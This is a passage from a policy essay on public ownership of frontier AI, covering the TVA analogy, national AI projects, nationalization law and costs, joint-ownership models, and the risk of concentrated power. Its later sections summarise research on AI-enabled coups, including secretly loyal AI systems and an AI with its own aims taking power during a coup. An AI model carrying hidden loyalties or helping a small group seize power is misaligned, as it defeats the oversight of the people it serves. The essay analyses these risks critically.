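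Supporters often compare public AI to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the largest public utility in the United States. The TVA grew out of a dam and factories that President Woodrow Wilson started building at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives during the First World War. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Henry Ford bid for the factories and a lease on the dam in 1921, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs, but Congress turned him down.

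In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to control floods, improve navigation and sell electricity. The TVA built dams along the Tennessee River and its tributaries, and power lines to carry their electricity. Phenomenal World (2026) credits the TVA and other New Deal institutions with electrifying rural America in about fifteen years, including regions that private companies had written off.

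President Franklin Roosevelt also wanted public power to serve as a "yardstick" for private prices. Regulators who suspected a company of overcharging had to rely largely on the company's own accounts, whereas a public producer could show what electricity cost to supply. The TVA sold power to towns and cooperatives and set the rates they charged households, starting at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month. A household that used 50 paid $1.50, compared with about $2.75 at the national average price. Private companies risked losing towns, which could build their own lines and switch to the TVA, and several nearby companies lowered their prices.

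The companies called the yardstick unfair because the TVA paid less tax, borrowed more cheaply, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. If a dam cost $100 million and accountants assigned $40 million to flood control and navigation, electricity customers would have to cover only $60 million, while a private company would have to recover the full cost of its dam from its customers. Public AI has the same problem. Universities pay many of the people who built Apertus, and its supercomputer also serves other sciences, so a low price for using Apertus would not prove that private developers overcharge.

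The comparison between public AI and the TVA is weakest on quality. The TVA's electricity was the same as a private company's, so customers needed to compare only prices, whereas AI models differ in what they can do. A dam also produces electricity for decades, while a model falls behind within months. And private utilities had local monopolies, while AI developers compete for customers around the world, and some charge less than the service costs to provide. A price yardstick would be more useful if most developers left the market and the rest raised their prices.

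The comparison works best when public bodies serve people whom companies neglect. Apertus's training data includes Romansh and Swiss German dialects, which have too few speakers to interest most private developers.

The TVA's later history also shows that public ownership does not determine what a supplier will do. In 1939 the TVA bought the main private utility in its area, which left it with no local competitor. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) says many people now cite the TVA's disappointing record as evidence that public ownership is a poor way to move to cleaner energy, but it questions that conclusion. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that the TVA's board is its only regulator and has approved a draft plan that relies mainly on new gas plants. Most of the expected growth in demand comes from data centres, so the TVA is now expanding partly to power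 private computing.

### Public developers and dangerous capability

A public option adds a developer without removing any, so it does not prevent a private company from training a dangerous system, releasing it or losing control of it. It can also add a little risk. In the earlier example of five licensed companies, adding a public developer with equally good security would raise the yearly chance that at least one developer loses its weights from about 23 to about 26 per cent.

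Apertus adds little danger because it is not very capable. Before releasing version 1.5, its developers tested whether it would help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and users must accept a use policy before downloading it. These precautions would do little to stop a determined criminal who had the weights of a more capable model.

Public developers may soon be able to train such a model. By simple proportion, 100,000 chips of the kind that trained Apertus could carry out about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, sixteen times the level at which EU law presumes a model poses a systemic risk. A public model that could compete with the best private coding models would also be good at finding flaws in software, and publishing its weights would give that ability to everyone. Keeping it on public servers would be safer, but outsiders could not inspect it as freely as they can inspect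 Apertus. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that transparency and safety can conflict, and suggest public audits for such cases.

Sitaraman and Pascal think the state should have a special role in high-risk AI. They would prefer that public employees be the first to encounter a superintelligence, if one appears, in a closed and classified facility. They argue that companies are under commercial pressure to release systems too soon, and that governments have long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. But this argument supports a secure laboratory, which need not offer the public any service. It also works only if the state builds the system before a company does, which is unlikely given the budgets in the table.

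The indirect benefits for safety are more convincing. Officials who build models themselves can better judge a company's safety claims, and public researchers can do safety work that brings in no revenue. A government with its own system can also block a dangerous private model without losing the only one it can use, though it still needs a law that lets it do so. Tan and colleagues call regulation essential, and see public AI as a way to provide the access that rules alone can't guarantee.

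A public developer therefore mainly addresses access and dependence. When David Lilienthal chaired the consultants on atomic energy in 1946, he had spent more than twelve years at the Tennessee Valley Authority and knew well how a public competitor could discipline private companies. He and his colleagues nevertheless wanted a single international authority to own the dangerous operations, because a public competitor producing bomb material would not have made the other producers safer.

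## Full ownership by one state or by several

Creating a public AI developer leaves private developers in place. A government that wants to direct the leading systems itself can buy or seize the companies that make them, or it can bring the country's researchers and computers into a single state-led project. Several governments could also own a laboratory together, but they would have to agree on who votes and who gets the money.

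### The forecast of a single national project

The usual model for a state-led project is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US government owned the plants, and private companies such as DuPont built and ran them under contract.

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series from June 2024, forecast that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or could protect its secrets from Chinese spies. He imagined that laboratories, cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, without a formal seizure. The core researchers would move to a secure site. Under this arrangement, the state could command the project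 without owning all of it.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Congress has not funded one. The closest programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

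Officials liken the Genesis Mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. But the mission uses AI for scientific research and does not aim to build one frontier model. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The federal government has committed a little over $5 billion. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of national output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be roughly $125 billion.

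Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he was right that the security services would become much more involved. But so far the government has relied on contracts, export rules and voluntary testing. The Cairo Review lists four events that could push it further: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Not all of these would require ownership. A military that depends on a model needs assured access to it, which a contract can provide if the company agrees to the terms.

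A national project could hire researchers and build data centres without buying an existing AI company. Private laboratories could then keep operating unless a law stopped them. Barnett and Scher write that a project trying to dominate AI worldwide would need to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid a war, keep control of its own systems, and turn its lead into a decisive advantage without letting anyone use the project to seize power. They also ask how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. Its leaders might be slow to see this, because stopping would mean giving up the lead the government created the project to win.

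### The proposal to take over failing companies

In an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the United States nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the financial markets. They think such a failure could well happen because each model has a short lifespan, the leading models perform similarly, and Chinese and open-source developers give similar ones away.

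After a takeover, the government would divide each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, and Congress would oversee it more closely than investors have. The computing part would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute. Researchers would receive pay in line with civil service salaries, and those who objected could leave.

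Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to make useful, open models from properly licensed data, without advertising. The laboratories would give up pursuing artificial general intelligence and limit training according to its cost and public benefit. Their plan is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's project, since he wanted the state to reach artificial general intelligence first.

The trigger is vague. A company whose shares have fallen by 80 per cent may still be able to pay its bills. Schneier and Sanders write of catching the companies "as they fall", which suggests they mean something close to insolvency. If lenders expected a rescue, they might lend more freely beforehand, so Congress would have to make clear that lenders would share the losses.

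Neither company is near that point. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, and Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls it the largest in history. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and delayed its own share offering, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

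The proposal's economic premise also weakens the case for it. If good models are becoming a commodity that others give away, the public would gain little from owning two more suppliers. Schneier and Sanders can answer that free models depend on the goodwill of companies and foreign developers, and that the skilled teams at OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard to reassemble if they broke up. This is a fair argument for rescuing the research staff, but a weaker one for keeping all the data centres.

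Running the laboratories would cost a lot even if the government got them cheaply. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress already oversees about $200 billion a year in research and development. Anthropic alone has about $70 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments due within a year, more than a third of that sum. A public laboratory that trained fewer models could spend much less, but it would fall behind the remaining private ones.

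### What American law allows

A US president cannot nationalize a company by order alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

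Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. He put Truman in the weakest position because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes. In 1947 it had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants during strikes.

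Congress has mostly been silent on nationalizing AI. A president who took over a laboratory in an emergency could try to use that silence to defend the takeover, but this would be much harder if Congress had already voted down a bill to allow it. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to fill government orders first, which is different from taking over a company. An older statute, the Military Selective Service Act, does allow the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", so it is a doubtful basis for seizing a software company.

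The court's remedy would also be weaker for AI than it was for steel. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and the owners got their mills back intact. In that time, officials could copy a company's model weights, and no court order could reliably undo that.

Congress could authorise a takeover if the government paid the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and a closed model's weights would probably qualify. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's plan, so officials could not reduce the compensation by threatening the company first. Ackerman's plan to take AI companies and pay their owners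 nothing would almost certainly fail in court if the shares still had value.

Banning an AI model may cost the government less than acquiring it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it required payment when officials demanded part of a farmer's raisin crop. By analogy, Congress might owe developers little if it made them delete a dangerous model, and much more if it kept the model for a public laboratory. Exclusive public holding bans private ownership and also transfers models to the state, so companies would have a strong claim to payment for whatever the state took and used.

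### What a purchase would cost

The purchase cost would be hard to predict, as Anthropic's first day of trading shows. Marketplace reports that the company was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2.01 trillion just before noon, and about $1.75 trillion at the close. OpenAI has no market price, so the table uses the valuation from its latest funding round.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
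| Value in November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3 trillion |
| With a 30 per cent premium, as in many voluntary takeovers | $2.28 trillion | $1.63 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| After an 80 per cent fall | $350 billion | $250 billion | $600 billion |

Three trillion dollars is about $8,800 for each American and more than 40 per cent of what the federal government spends in a year. If the Treasury borrowed it at 4.5 per cent, the interest would be $135 billion a year. Neither company earns anything close to that in profit. The purchase would still leave Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, in private hands. SpaceX alone is worth nearly $2 trillion.

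A government that bought the companies at a fair price and ran them for profit would own something worth what it had paid. If it instead gave models away or held them back for safety, it would have paid for future profits it did not intend to collect, and much of the $3 trillion would be a real cost to the public.

The state would also take on the companies' contracts, including Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion. Unless it could use all that computing power or negotiate its way out of the contracts, it would owe large sums to other technology companies for years.

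### How a rescue differs

A company becomes much cheaper once it has failed, as General Motors did. The carmaker was running out of money in late 2008, and a rescue bill failed in the Senate that December. President Bush then lent it money from a fund that Congress had created for financial institutions, a use of the law that critics disputed. General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, and the next month a new company financed by the government bought the parts worth keeping.

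The US Treasury put in about $50 billion and received about 61 per cent of the new company, along with some debt and preferred shares. A union health fund, the Canadian and Ontario governments, and the old company's creditors got the rest of the ordinary shares. The old shareholders received nothing. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 and lost more than $10 billion overall.

Bankruptcy would change the price of an AI company in the same way. Suppose a laboratory owes $200 billion, and the best offer for its business is $60 billion. The government could buy the business for slightly more than that, creditors would recover about 30 cents on the dollar, and shareholders would lose everything. A bankrupt company can also abandon contracts it no longer wants, leaving its suppliers to claim as creditors. This matters a great deal for a company that has committed to spend hundreds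 of billions of dollars on computing.

The government would have to move quickly, because companies such as Microsoft or Google might bid for the same researchers and models and would not have to wait for a vote in Congress. The bankruptcy court would look for the best offer, so a public buyer would need money ready or a law that gave it priority.

In other respects General Motors is a poor model for Schneier and Sanders. Washington saved the carmaker largely to protect jobs at its factories, suppliers and dealers, while an AI laboratory employs few people relative to its value. The Treasury also promised to stay out of daily management and sell as soon as it could. Schneier and Sanders want permanent public ownership and a different purpose for the AI companies. The rescue is a precedent for the state acquiring such companies cheaply, but it is little evidence of how well the state would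 run them.

### The record of state-owned firms

Most studies find that private companies outperform comparable state-owned ones. In a 1989 paper, Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States and found that state-owned and partly state-owned firms were less profitable and less efficient than private ones. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reached a similar conclusion in *From State to Market* (2001), their survey of research on privatization.

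Part of the gap may come from which companies states own. Governments often take over firms that are already failing and ask them to preserve jobs or serve unprofitable regions. Kathryn Dewenter and Paul Malatesta (2001) found that much of the improvement in privatized companies came in the years before the sale. This suggests that a state can reform a company it owns, though officials may do so because they expect to sell it.

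Competition also matters. Canada's two main railways, one public and one private, competed for the same customers. Douglas Caves and Laurits Christensen (1980) compared them and found no evidence that the public one was less efficient. A state that bought one of several competing AI companies might therefore do better than a state that merged them all.

The evidence on innovation is less one-sided. Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero found that privatized European companies became less committed to research after the sale, although lower spending does not necessarily mean fewer useful discoveries. Shang-Jin Wei and colleagues (2017) found that state-owned companies in China received more subsidies, while private companies got more patents from additional research spending. Patents are a rough measure, but the finding fits with private companies having made most of China's best-known AI models.

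None of these studies covers an organisation much like a frontier laboratory. They mainly concern established industries, where a manager can fall behind for years without losing the whole business. In AI, a delay of six months can turn the best model into an ordinary one, so a public laboratory would lose its lead through an inefficiency that a state railway could survive.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects poor results for a more general reason. He calls markets a discovery process, in which companies try competing ideas to find out which ones work. Officials who owned AI companies would have to decide in advance which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also worries that government ownership could harm free speech and national competitiveness, and points to the history of government control over communications technology.

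Thierer applies this argument to "soft" nationalization too, including equity stakes, because he thinks every version assumes that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. The argument works much better against a single national project than against small shareholdings, because a government with a tenth of the non-voting shares doesn't choose a technical approach.

A national project can also try several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium by three methods and developed both uranium and plutonium bombs. But its leaders knew exactly what they were trying to make. An AI developer has to discover what millions of customers will find useful, and a committee is much less likely to guess that correctly.

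### When a slower laboratory is the aim

Supporters of state ownership who fear AI can accept nearly all of this evidence. Ackerman wants the state to guard AI as a weapon, and profit does not measure how well a state guards a weapon. If private competition makes development dangerously fast, a public laboratory that releases models more slowly may be doing what its supporters want.

This reply works if the state slows dangerous work while protective work continues, but ordinary inefficiency slows both. If slow hiring and long approvals halve the speed of all research, the laboratory will build a dangerous model later but understand it no better when it does. Legislators and outside researchers would still gain time to prepare. A policy of deliberate delay, with more staff on safety, would achieve more than accidental slowness.

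Governments are not reliably good at security either. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on more than 21 million people, including files from background checks for security clearances. A public AI laboratory would need to follow the example of the US nuclear laboratories, which protect their secrets better than the government's personnel office did.

The safety argument also depends on which companies the government leaves out. A slow public laboratory reduces the danger only if its private rivals are slow too. A government that bought only OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have let Google, SpaceX or a Chinese company take the lead.

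### Whether the researchers would stay

The Cairo Review warns that a Chinese seizure could drive away the best researchers. This risk is probably greater in the United States, because California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Most federal employees on the standard pay scale cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers receive millions. A public AI laboratory could pay more by following the national-laboratory model, which Schneier and Sanders favour, although they want civil-service pay. Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories and employ the scientists, who are therefore not on the civil-service pay scale. Taxpayers might object to the higher salaries at a public AI laboratory.

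How the state acquires the company also affects whether its researchers stay. If the state pays full market value, many researchers who own shares will become rich enough to stop working. If it waits until the company fails, their shares will be worthless and the best researchers may already have left. A government could offer large bonuses to those who stay, but this would raise the cost of the purchase or undercut the promise of no golden parachutes.

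Some researchers would stay because of their convictions. Both companies began by promising to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and a public laboratory could appeal to people who still want to do that. It would lose others who joined the companies to avoid working for a military power.

### The effect on China

According to the Cairo Review, some Chinese analysts believe that Washington will not let private values override its security claims. They see proof in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and in Anthropic engineers' work inside the National Security Agency. An American takeover would confirm their view. Americans often assume that Beijing already effectively controls Chinese laboratories. Each government may mistake the other's supervision of companies for war preparations.

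China could respond to an American nationalization with a takeover of its own, but The Cairo Review expects other measures first, such as stricter licences, mandatory access for officials and control over who gets chips. Beijing relies on ambitious private firms to keep up and would not want to damage them. It might go further if it believed that American laboratories had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on companies that did not share its aims. A sudden American nationalization could look like evidence that the laboratories had crossed that threshold.

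A rival might also attack the project. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which states slow one another's AI programmes by threatening sabotage. They doubt this arrangement would be stable, because each state must be able to monitor the others' programmes and attack them. A single project would be an obvious target, but it would also be easier to defend than several companies.

US government ownership could also put off foreign customers. The Cairo Review argues that American restrictions already make China's open models more attractive, because Washington cannot withdraw them. A foreign bank that worried about an 18-day suspension of a private model would have more reason to worry about relying on a US government agency.

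The clearest diplomatic advantage of national ownership is that it makes an agreement with another country easier to keep. A government that owned its country's only frontier laboratory could order it to stop, and foreign inspectors would know where to go. To stop private developers, the government would need a law and could face years of lawsuits. But this advantage helps only if both countries want an agreement, and the same authority makes it easier for a government to race if it wants to win.

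### Laboratories that several states own

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most familiar example of joint ownership. Its 25 member states pay roughly in proportion to their national incomes, but each has one vote in the governing council. Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has no more votes than Serbia. CERN makes no profit to share, but its members benefit from the research, their scientists' access to the machines, and contracts for their companies.

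A "CERN for AI" would give small states control far out of proportion to their financial contributions, and would give nobody a right to income. Large states might refuse to pay most of the bill for a system that others could direct. CERN's founding agreement also requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. An AI laboratory could follow the ban on military work, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat much of the purpose of guarding it.

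*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) raises two further problems with a CERN for AI. Spying hardly matters in basic physics, but it would be hard to stop in an AI project with staff from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection. Bostrom also doubts that governments would currently fund a version big enough to lead the field. CERN's annual budget is under $2 billion, about what the four largest American technology companies were planning to invest each day in 2026.

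Intelsat was more like a business. It began in 1964 as a consortium of governments and telecommunications operators that built a worldwide satellite network. Members invested roughly in line with their use of the system, and received votes and financial returns in proportion to their investment. The American member, a private company that Congress had created, began with a share of about 61 per cent. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, and a separate assembly gave each country one vote.

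With a cap like that, a state that had put in 61 per cent of the money would still collect 61 per cent of any surplus but would need allies to win a vote. This could suit AI, because the United States would want a return that matched its contribution, while other countries would want some protection against American control. Countries too poor to invest would have little return or protection beyond their votes in the assembly.

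Intelsat did not keep others out of the business. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival, Intersputnik, and that several countries launched their own satellites. Intelsat later became a private company.

### Bostrom's company with worldwide shareholders

Bostrom thinks these treaty bodies would take too long to build. He instead proposes an open global investment model, in which one or more ordinary private corporations would develop AI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere, including in rival countries. A single country might be limited to about 20 per cent. The home government would still regulate the company, and could block a product or stop development, but it would promise not to nationalize it.

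Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, every share receives the same profit, but Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Class B and Class C might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties.

Control of the company could depend largely on who gets the Class C shares. In a company with a million Class A shares, 100,000 Class B and 10,000 Class C, the Class C holders would receive less than 1 per cent of the profits but cast 83 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his figures are only an illustration and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely. But a company could follow his outline and still leave control with a few people.

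He argues that the model is fairer to the world than an American takeover, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that shares in the company would be about as unequal as share ownership generally, at 0.90 to 0.92. A project that only Americans owned, in equal shares, would score about 0.96.

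The comparison is sound for income if people buy these shares as they buy others, and taxes on profits would spread the money further. The comparison is much weaker for control. The company's score depends on votes being proportional to financial stakes, which Bostrom's share classes do not guarantee. His model also gives no vote to people who own no shares, whereas citizens of a democracy don't have to buy their vote. He suggests that charities and governments could hold shares for people who have none.

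Foreign investors would need to believe that Washington would not seize the company once it became powerful. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and a switch that would let a large enough group of foreign governments shut down American data centres. He also expects rich and influential shareholders to defend the company against confiscation. Some of these protections would make AI less safe, because copies of the weights in several countries give thieves more targets, and shareholders who resist a seizure may also resist a costly safety rule.

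He admits that ordinary regulation could be too slow if AI advanced very fast. The company and the government would then have to work closely, perhaps with officials inside the company or through a formal partnership. At that point his model would look much like soft nationalization, and investors might want stronger guarantees.

The market has moved towards Bostrom's model since he published it in June 2025. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the buyers in Anthropic's private placement. Hindustan Times reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates have joined OpenAI's latest round. But the US government has made none of the promises against nationalization that Bostrom wants, and its treatment of Anthropic is unlikely to have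 reassured foreign investors.

| Arrangement | Who has the control rights | Who has the income rights |
|---|---|---|
| National takeover or project | One government | Its treasury |
| CERN-style laboratory | Member states, with one vote each | Nobody, since it makes no profit |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states, mostly by investment | Member states, by investment |
| Bostrom's company | Shareholders, by votes per share, within the home government's rules | Shareholders equally per share, after tax |

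Tax gives the home country an extra share of the income. If Bostrom's company made a taxable profit of $100 billion in the United States, the federal government could collect $21 billion at the standard corporate rate. A foreign state with a tenth of the shares would then be entitled to at most $7.9 billion, even if the company paid out all the remaining profit. In an untaxed consortium, a tenth of the profit would be $10 billion. Bostrom recognises this as a reason for other countries to prefer the Intelsat model.

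None of the joint arrangements would stop a country from building AI on its own. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have avoided this problem by making an international authority the only lawful operator of dangerous atomic plants. Bostrom suggests that if the great powers were ever willing to close their own projects in favour of a shared one, they might also accept an American company with foreign shareholders. China would have good reason to refuse, because with a fifth of the votes it could lose every decision, and the company would still have to obey American law.

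## The objection that public ownership concentrates power

A government that owned the most capable AI systems might use them to stay in power against its citizens' wishes. This is the main objection to public ownership, and it applies even if the government acquired the systems lawfully and keeps them safe from thieves. The argument runs:

1. Advanced AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation limits what rulers can do.
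2. Public ownership gives that AI to the government, which already commands the army and the police.
3. Courts, legislatures and elections restrain a government only because people carry out their decisions.
4. Public ownership can therefore remove the restraints on a government.

The objection is only that public ownership can concentrate power, so examples of well-behaved governments don't refute it. A ruler who escaped every restraint might never have to give up power, so one such case could outweigh many harmless ones.

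### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on other people to make arrests and collect taxes. Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on this dependence in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), where he argued that rulers lose their power when enough people stop obeying. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, where the coup's opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days.

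Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army crushed the protests anyway.

Suppose a ruler needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If AI lets the ruler manage with two operators who are each as likely to refuse, the chance that both obey is 81 per cent. Real officers, however, watch one another, and Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that they tend to support whichever side they expect to win. An early refusal can therefore set off many more, and a ruler with obedient machines would face fewer early refusals.

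AI can replace some officials sooner than it can replace soldiers. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, often without any official reviewing the case. A clerk who had to sign each accusation might have noticed that something was wrong. The software was primitive by today's standards, and the people it accused could still go to court. Russia and Ukraine fight with enormous numbers of drones, but people still build, launch and usually steer them. A state that relied on AI would also need engineers, power stations and a supply of chips, many of which come from Taiwan.

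The claim that AI can replace the people rulers depend on is therefore a forecast and is only partly true today. But a ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. If AI did most of the work, the ruler could choose the few remaining people for their loyalty and pay them very well.

An AI system might also refuse to help if its developer trained it to reject unlawful orders, and it might hold out longer than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal from every copy at once, whereas no government can change the consciences of a whole army overnight.

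### What a change of owner adds

A government can replace soldiers with AI systems it does not own. Bostrom points out that the US government typically has no ownership stake in the companies that make its most advanced weapons, but has a great deal of control over them because it is their main customer and regulates them closely. Buying obedient machines from such a company would reduce the government's need for soldiers just as building them would.

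Public ownership removes an outside party that can refuse the government's demands or tell others what is happening. When Anthropic refused to lift its two restrictions on Claude, the Pentagon could punish the company but not overrule it. If the government had owned Anthropic, an official could have lifted the restrictions with an internal order, and the company could not have gone to court.

A private company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because a rival may agree to what it refused. The force of the objection also depends on which part of the state owns the system. It is much stronger against a national laboratory that answers to the same person as the armed forces than against a city that runs a translation model or the Swiss universities behind Apertus, neither of which commands an army.

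The claim about courts and elections is largely correct. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 78* (1788) that judges depend on the executive even to enforce their judgments. Truman gave the steel mills back after losing the steel case in 1952, but the court had no troops to force him to. Elections likewise need people to count the votes and officials who will take orders from the winner. Both institutions therefore depend on human cooperation, even though no statute lists it as a safeguard.

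Replacing people with AI weakens the restraints on a government whether or not the government owns the AI. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that public ownership weakens them further when it also leaves nobody outside the government with comparable systems or the right to refuse.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) analyzes the extreme case, in which a few people use AI to seize a country. It identifies three risk factors. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty that its users cannot detect. A small group might have exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at planning, persuasion, cyberattack and other skills useful for taking power.

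Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that coups have been difficult because even a dictator has needed many people to fight, govern and keep the economy running, and those people could refuse. AI that performs as well as the best human experts could do much of this work, so a plotter would have to persuade fewer people. If AI also speeds up AI research, a developer's small lead could grow large before outsiders understand what its AI can do.

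The risk factors apply to companies as well as states, and the three authors name heads of AI companies among the possible plotters. Heads of state have the best opportunity to deploy personally loyal systems because they can order the army to use them. Secret loyalties are a danger wherever an insider can tamper with training. Exclusive access depends on how many developers there are and whom they serve. A national project that absorbed every developer would therefore increase the risk of exclusive access much more than a government shareholding in several of them would.

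Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. The analysis relies on historical comparison and on inference about how AI systems more capable than any yet studied would behave. It shows how a coup could happen but doesn't measure how likely one is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar can fairly reply that it would be unwise to wait for direct evidence, since the first successful coup might be permanent. But the same reply would also justify precautions against private rulers and uncontrolled AI, so it can't settle which danger deserves more weight.

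The plotters would also have to trust the AI they used. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control, so the attempt would make it much easier for a system with its own aims to take power. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it also means that a failed coup could be worse for everyone else than a successful one.

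### One national project or several developers

The number of developers matters partly because each can watch the others. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, compares a single Western project with several in terms of racing, security and power.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. A government could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also help safety, because companies have reason to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

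The effect on racing with China is less clear. Combining all Western chips might speed up the project and give the United States a longer lead, part of which it could use to pause. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might merge its own laboratories in response or try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

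A single project might be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging the developers would help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources to attack a well-defended site and would have more reason to try.

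They worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to share its best systems. It would also work more closely with the White House, because it would not have to compete with other companies for the president's attention. The government could require the project to sell access or stay out of politics, but those rules would be easier to abandon than competition is to escape, because a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

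In the earlier example of five licensed companies, more holders meant more chances of theft. By similar arithmetic, having several developers makes abuse more likely to be detected. Suppose each of four rivals has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering that a fifth company has tampered with its models. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is about 59 per cent. A single project has no such rivals. The estimate overstates the benefit of competition, because companies see one another's products more easily than their internal systems.

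Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably be worse overall, but they stress that they are very uncertain. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a better chance of slowing down. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

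Events since 2024 have weakened part of their case for having several developers. They thought the US government could regulate racing between companies and would provide or require strong security, but by November 2026 it had mostly relied on voluntary promises. However, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic strengthens their warning about power, since it shows how officials may react when a developer refuses them.

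### The power of private owners

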